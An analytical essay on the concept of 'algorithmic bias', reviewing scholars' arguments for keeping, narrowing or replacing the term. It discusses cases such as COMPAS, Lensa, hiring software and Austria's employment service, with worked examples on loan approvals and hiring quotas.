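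In both tests, the developer chose the questions and used one of its own models as the grader, so a slant shared by the grader and the tested model could go unnoticed. The tests also apply different standards. A model that refused every political request would do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, which is why the company counts refusals separately, but badly on OpenAI's overall score. To improve on Anthropic's measure, a developer would have to make paired answers more alike, but improving on OpenAI's might mean changing an answer that already matched its pair.

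Even-handedness can also conflict with truth-seeking. If one user asks for evidence that a vaccine is safe and another asks for evidence that it is deadly, writing equally confident essays for both would be even-handed but would mislead one of them.

The truth-seeking principle similarly doesn't settle what a hiring program should predict. In a December 2025 order, Trump complained that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. If the imaginary program predicts who has experience, raising the women's scores would make it less accurate. But if the employer wants to know who could do the job well after a month's training, the existing scores may already be inaccurate, because they rate women low for lacking experience that employers denied them the chance to get.

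## Arguments for keeping and for replacing the word

A lawyer, a New York City auditor and a statistician could agree on all the facts about a hiring program and still disagree about whether it is biased. Some researchers therefore want people to use the word more carefully, and others want to replace it. They make four complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

### One word for different problems

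In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London complain that public debate lumps so many problems together under "algorithmic bias" that the term has "little coherent content". One of their examples is a self-driving car that may have to choose between its passengers and people in the street. People disagree about whether the car should count every life equally or may give its passengers extra weight, so somebody can call it biased whichever rule the developers choose.

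"Unbiased" can be as unclear as "bias". Suppose gender helps predict how well people will do a job. A program that uses gender breaks a moral or legal norm, while one that ignores it departs from the statistics, so no program can be unbiased by both standards.

Specialists mix up different problems too. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, examined 415 papers and found that researchers use the same labels for two things:

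- uneven performance, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women than with men
- dependence on a protected characteristic, as when a bank's program approves a larger share of men than of women.

Each problem was the subject of more than 240 papers, and some dealt with both. Several papers used an example of one problem to motivate work on the other.

Solving one of these problems can create the other. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a loan would repay it, and a program approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes but approves 20 more men than women. If the bank insists on approving 50 of each, the program has to refuse at least ten men who would repay and approve at least ten women who would not. The approval rates now match, but the program makes different mistakes about men and women.

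The confusion is probably wider than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues left out papers on inductive bias, sampling bias and several other kinds.

Research on programs that process language has a similar problem. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) cites a 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues of papers about bias in these programs. According to the survey, most of the papers "fail to engage critically with what constitutes 'bias' in the first place" and often rely on unstated assumptions about what makes a system harmful, to whom and why.

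The ambiguity can lead to absurd conclusions, as *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) shows. Many AI researchers believe that people are algorithms, because they think the mind is a kind of computer program. Some also believe that algorithms cannot be biased, because a formula has no prejudices. Together these beliefs imply that people cannot be biased.

Bridewell and colleagues avoid this conclusion by specifying which algorithms and which bias they mean. If people are general learning algorithms, and such algorithms have no social bias before they learn from any data, then people have no social bias before they have any experience. That isn't absurd, though it could be false, since a tendency to sort people into groups might be innate.

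This supports the usual reply to the complaint that "bias" is ambiguous, which is that writers can name the standard they have in mind. Danks and London ask writers to do this, but not to give up the word. Naming the standard is impossible for a writer who never had one in mind, but another word wouldn't help then either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that people also disagree about what fairness is, so a writer who replaced "biased" with "unfair" would still have to explain what they meant.

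### Blaming the data for an unjust society

Another complaint is that the word "bias" leads people to look for a fault in the data or the code, even when the cause is the way society works. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) finds that writers on AI use "bias" to mean either "inaccurate" or "undesirable". Engineers can often deal with inaccuracy by collecting better data, but calling a result undesirable doesn't tell them what result to aim for.

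Zajko also thinks developers can defend themselves by blaming biased data, which places the problem outside their own work. He prefers to discuss inequality and power, because these terms lead people to ask how some groups stay ahead of others. For example, equal chances of paid work make little difference to women if everyone still expects them to do most of the unpaid work.

Kinjal Dave, in an essay for the research institute Data & Society, argues that calling an algorithm biased treats it like a flawed person, when it is part of how a school, business or government operates. Dave says this makes people worry too much about what the programmers intended, and traces the problem to the word's history in social psychology. In 1922 Walter Lippmann popularised the modern sense of "stereotype", a distorted picture of a group in someone's mind. Psychologists later developed theories of bias from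 this idea, so "bias" also came to mean a fault in how an individual sees other people. Dave would rather start from "institutional racism", a term Kwame Ture and Charles V. Hamilton coined in 1967 for the way accepted institutions produce racially unequal results.

The history is weak evidence about what the word means now. Friedman and Nissenbaum's preexisting bias and NIST's systemic bias both come from social institutions, and neither requires a flawed individual. Dave could still be right that most people hear the word differently, but the essay gives no evidence of how they hear it.

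Blaming society for bias can also excuse the developer. In 2022 Prisma Labs added a feature to its photo app, Lensa, that turned selfies into artistic portraits. One reporter, an Asian woman, got pictures of herself topless or in skimpy clothes, while her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. The company said that the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, reflected human biases because it had learned from unfiltered internet content.

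Edenberg and Wood don't dispute that the internet is full of such pictures, but they object that someone chose to train on unfiltered content and that anyone could have predicted the result. Prisma Labs also chose to build a product on that model. The company's explanation mentioned society, as Dave and Zajko would want, but drew attention away from the company itself.

### Comparing groups when the decision itself may be wrong

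Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers who studied gender in word vectors, worries instead that the search for racial gaps has crowded out another question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of crimes they might commit if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Some people think this is wrong whatever the defendant's race, though Narayanan doesn't take a side.

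He cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. From the answers, they concluded that jail does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone, and that no existing risk program could identify people who pose that risk. If they are right, a court that equalised COMPAS's error rates would still be jailing people without good reason.

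Hiring software raises a similar problem. Companies that sell it advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Retorio, a program that scores applicants from videos, gave the same video a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

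A program that accepted applicants by coin toss would do well in the audit New York City requires, because it would select about the same share of every large group. Applicants could still reasonably complain that the company was wasting their time.

Helen Nissenbaum, who helped define biased computer systems in 1996, came to think that bias could be a distraction. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum discuss a face recognition system that works poorly on women of colour. If its developers collected more pictures of these women, the system would perform more equally, but it would also make the women easier to watch. They argue that admitting to bias can be a strategic concession, because promising to repair a system assumes that it should be built. Zajko similarly notes that predatory lenders could target everybody equally in a world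 without bias.

A defender of the word could reply that no word covers every wrong, and that people still use "theft" even though it doesn't cover murder. Kelly's clearest cases of bias break a requirement to treat like cases alike. A court that jails too many people of every race may be unjust without being biased in that way.

This reply is fair, but the complaint is also about attention, which is harder to assess. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. He also credits campaigners against algorithmic discrimination with some successes. Amazon, for instance, abandoned a program for rating résumés after finding that it had a gender bias. Amsterdam's tests for bias also helped persuade the city to stop using Smart Check, so looking for gaps between groups doesn't always lead to a small repair.

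### Blaming the machine

In the 2018 blog post *Algorithmic bias: important topic, problematic term*, Stadelmann objects to "algorithmic" more than to "bias". Computer scientists often use "algorithm" for a general method, such as a way of sorting any list. Stadelmann thinks the public sees algorithms as basic parts of the digital world, as engines are of cars. "Algorithmic bias" could then sound like a warning that the whole technology is beyond repair.

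He argues that all bias in computer programs ultimately comes from people. He therefore prefers more specific terms, such as "selection bias" when someone chooses the wrong data or model, and "dataset bias" when a model picks up a pattern from its data.

These terms would help in some cases, but "dataset bias" would be wrong for the Toronto classes, where the list of pupils was accurate. The term would also hide the developers' part in Hooker's example of compression, which can make a model worse at recognising a rare group. Tracing a bias to "people" doesn't show whether they were programmers, managers or the writers of the training text.

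Calling a machine biased doesn't have to imply that it is to blame. People call a bathroom scale biased without blaming it. Traag and Waltman distinguish between causing a result and being responsible for it. If an applicant's gender affects whether a panel funds her research, her gender is one cause of the decision, but the panel is responsible for it. In the same way, an algorithm can cause an unfair result while the people who chose to use it are responsible.

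Companies may have reasons to blur this distinction. Edenberg and Wood warn that a company could blame its system's decisions, then keep the discussion stuck on whether a machine can have intentions. This is a good reason for accusations to mention people, as Stadelmann wants, though identifying the specific people would help more.

### What the broad word can do

A university department that forbade only prejudice might catch Mr. T but could miss Ms. O, who sincerely rejects his views, and MatGPT, which has no views. Johnson's broad use of "bias" covers all three and encourages the department to look for the same pattern in each. Understanding a problem in one case, such as selective labels, may then help with another.

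Another advantage of Kelly's pejorative sense is that calling Mr. T biased accuses him of breaking a norm he ought to follow. Saying only that his decisions show a disparity would be true but too weak, since a disparity can have an innocent cause. Narayanan observes that people respond more readily to discrimination than to equally serious problems, such as the lack of a way to appeal. He thinks this helped journalists convince the public that automated decisions could be dangerous.

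But it is hard to have both advantages at once. Johnson's sense of "bias" also covers harmless assumptions, such as the assumption that light comes from above. The more often people call harmless things biased, the weaker the accusation becomes.

Edenberg and Wood object that under Danks and London's neutral definition, which counts any deviation from a standard as a bias, no system will ever be free of bias. Opponents of change could then treat a demand for unbiased algorithms as impossible to meet, even though the people making it only want an end to racism or sexism.

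Danks and London could answer that naming a moral standard makes "bias" an accusation again. Nobody is at fault merely because a car is biased relative to average American driving. But if a program is biased because it gives equally sick patients unequal care, someone ought to correct it.

### Defining bias by its causes

Traag and Waltman keep the word but narrow its meaning. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. The usual sense of "disparity" doesn't require a bias. They call an outcome unfair with respect to race if it has a racial disparity in their sense.

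In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, for instance, the company required a high-school education without a business need, and race affected who had one. Traag and Waltman therefore say that the company's hiring had no racial bias, but had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity.

These definitions help people decide where to act. In another of their examples, a gender bias leads women to do more childcare than men, and employers are less likely to hire people who look after children. Suppose that 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have childcare duties. If employers hire 20 per cent of people with these duties and 50 per cent of everyone else, they hire 32 women and 44 men.

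A campaign against sexism among these employers would achieve nothing, because they already treat men and women with the same duties alike. A quota could bring the totals to 38 women and 38 men. But if it raised all women's chances and lowered all men's in proportion, the results would be odd:

| | Chance of a job before the quota | Chance after the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Woman without childcare duties | 50% | 59% |
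| Woman with childcare duties | 20% | 24% |
| Man without childcare duties | 50% | 43% |
| Man with childcare duties | 20% | 17% |

Such a quota most benefits women without childcare duties, and it leaves men who look after children worse off than before. Traag and Waltman think it could strengthen the idea that anyone who wants a career should avoid childcare. They still accept that quotas may be justified when the original bias lies in the past and nobody can undo it.

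Their definition of bias has a strange consequence, which they point out. Suppose a panel gives women lower marks, and a researcher calls this a gender bias. A colleague then discovers that the panel was reacting to the applicants' clothes and would have given a man in the same clothes the same low mark. This makes the effect of gender indirect, so it no longer counts as a gender bias, though the women's marks haven't changed. It still counts as a disparity, because disparities can be indirect.

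A diagram of causes can also leave out why someone chose a rule. If Duke Power chose its requirements to keep Black workers out, it would be misleading to say that its hiring had no racial bias.

Causes are also harder to establish than differences. Studies of police shootings often use records of people whom officers stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker suspicion, the Black people in the records will tend to be less threatening than the white people. Officers might then shoot a smaller share of the Black people they stop than of the white people, even if they are quicker to shoot a Black person than an equally threatening white one. Traag and Waltman argue that this problem undermines a well-known study by Roland Fryer, which found no racial bias in police shootings.

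### Justice, harm and discrimination

Edenberg and Wood would move the discussion from neutral deviations to justice. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would accept if they didn't know their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the Asian reporter or one of her male colleagues would have good reason to reject how Lensa drew them.

Edenberg and Wood want developers to consult the people a system is likely to harm while still designing it. They also suggest that companies might have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a system, as American drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

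One advantage of this vocabulary is that it can express complaints that don't compare groups, such as the complaint that courts shouldn't jail people because of a prediction. Edenberg and Wood also use it to argue that people could demand something better than either a biased program or the present, biased staff, instead of having to choose between the two.

The drawback is that people disagree about justice too. Edenberg and Wood concede that a company could use these disagreements as an excuse to do nothing. They reply that people agree about some clear cases, such as the injustice of racial discrimination.

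Many disputes are less clear, such as the one over Amazon's free same-day delivery, which in 2016 was available only in certain neighbourhoods. An investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely to live in one of these neighbourhoods as white residents were. Amazon said it chose them for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust because it continued the effects of past racial inequality, but he also asks how much of that inequality one company has to remedy, and who should decide. He thinks these are matters for democratic politics and can't be settled by a scholar's definition of fairness.

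Other critics prefer to talk about harm. Edenberg and Wood use Kate Crawford's distinction between *allocative harms*, where a system withholds something such as a loan, and *representational harms*, where it reinforces a group's low standing. Lensa's portraits did representational harm. Comparing how often men and women got jobs or loans would not have revealed it, because the app provided neither. But not every harm is wrong. A lender may harm someone by refusing her a loan she could never repay, so anyone who uses this vocabulary still needs a standard for identifying wrongful harms.

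The law already sets standards for "discrimination", and courts enforce them, which is an advantage of using that word. But it covers less than "bias", because American law protects only certain characteristics, mainly in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. An applicant who gets a low score because there is no bookshelf behind him may have no legal claim, even though the reason is arbitrary. A new government may also enforce the rules differently.

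### Three cases described twice

The difference between a bare accusation of bias and a fuller one is easiest to see in examples. Here are three earlier cases as a critic might describe them:

- The Austrian employment service's algorithm was biased against women.
- The American healthcare program was biased against Black patients.
- The assignment of online classes in Toronto was biased against Chinese-Canadian pupils.

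All three sentences are defensible, but they sound so alike that a reader might expect the same remedy to work each time. Collecting better data, the most familiar remedy, would not have solved any of the three problems. The Austrian model could have had perfect records and still predicted worse prospects for women. The medical bills and the list of pupils' names were already accurate.

A second description gives the standard that each system broke, the step at which it did so and who could do something about it:

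| | Standard | Step | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Nobody should get less help because of an earlier injustice | Deciding how to use the scores | The employment service |
| Healthcare | Equally sick patients should have the same chance of extra care | Choosing what to predict | The program's manufacturer, or the hospitals and insurers using it |
| Toronto | Every pupil should have the same chance of having to wait | Choosing the order in which to fill classes | The school boards |

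The remedies are now easier to see. The employment service could give more help to people with low scores, the manufacturer could predict illness instead of cost, and the school boards could draw lots.

The last column lists who could act, which isn't always who is to blame. The school boards could have used a lottery even if they had no reason to foresee the harm. In Austria, employers who discriminated against women would be to blame for part of the gap in job prospects. The employment service could avoid adding to that gap, but it couldn't close it alone. Dave and Zajko would probably want the employers in the table too, and someone could add a row for them.

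The table also omits a similarity between the cases. In each one, a group that had often been at a disadvantage fared worse, though this did not require anyone involved to dislike its members. The word "biased" makes this similarity obvious, but a reader who saw only the separate standards and steps might miss it.

The table doesn't list every possible standard. Parents in Toronto might say that every pupil should start school on time. A lottery would break that standard as badly as alphabetical order did, and the step to blame would be the slow hiring of teachers. This complaint doesn't compare groups, so naming the standard can bring back the kind of question that Narayanan fears people will forget, as do Powles and Nissenbaum.

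The healthcare standard is the least controversial of the three, and using the word "biased" on its own probably did little harm there. The Austrian standard is the most disputed. A defender of the employment service could reject that standard and say that training money should go wherever it gets the most people into work. The two sides would then be arguing about how to spend the money instead of about the word "biased".

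They could also compare similar job seekers who did and did not get a place on a course, including those in the lowest-scoring group, to check whether the service met its defender's standard.
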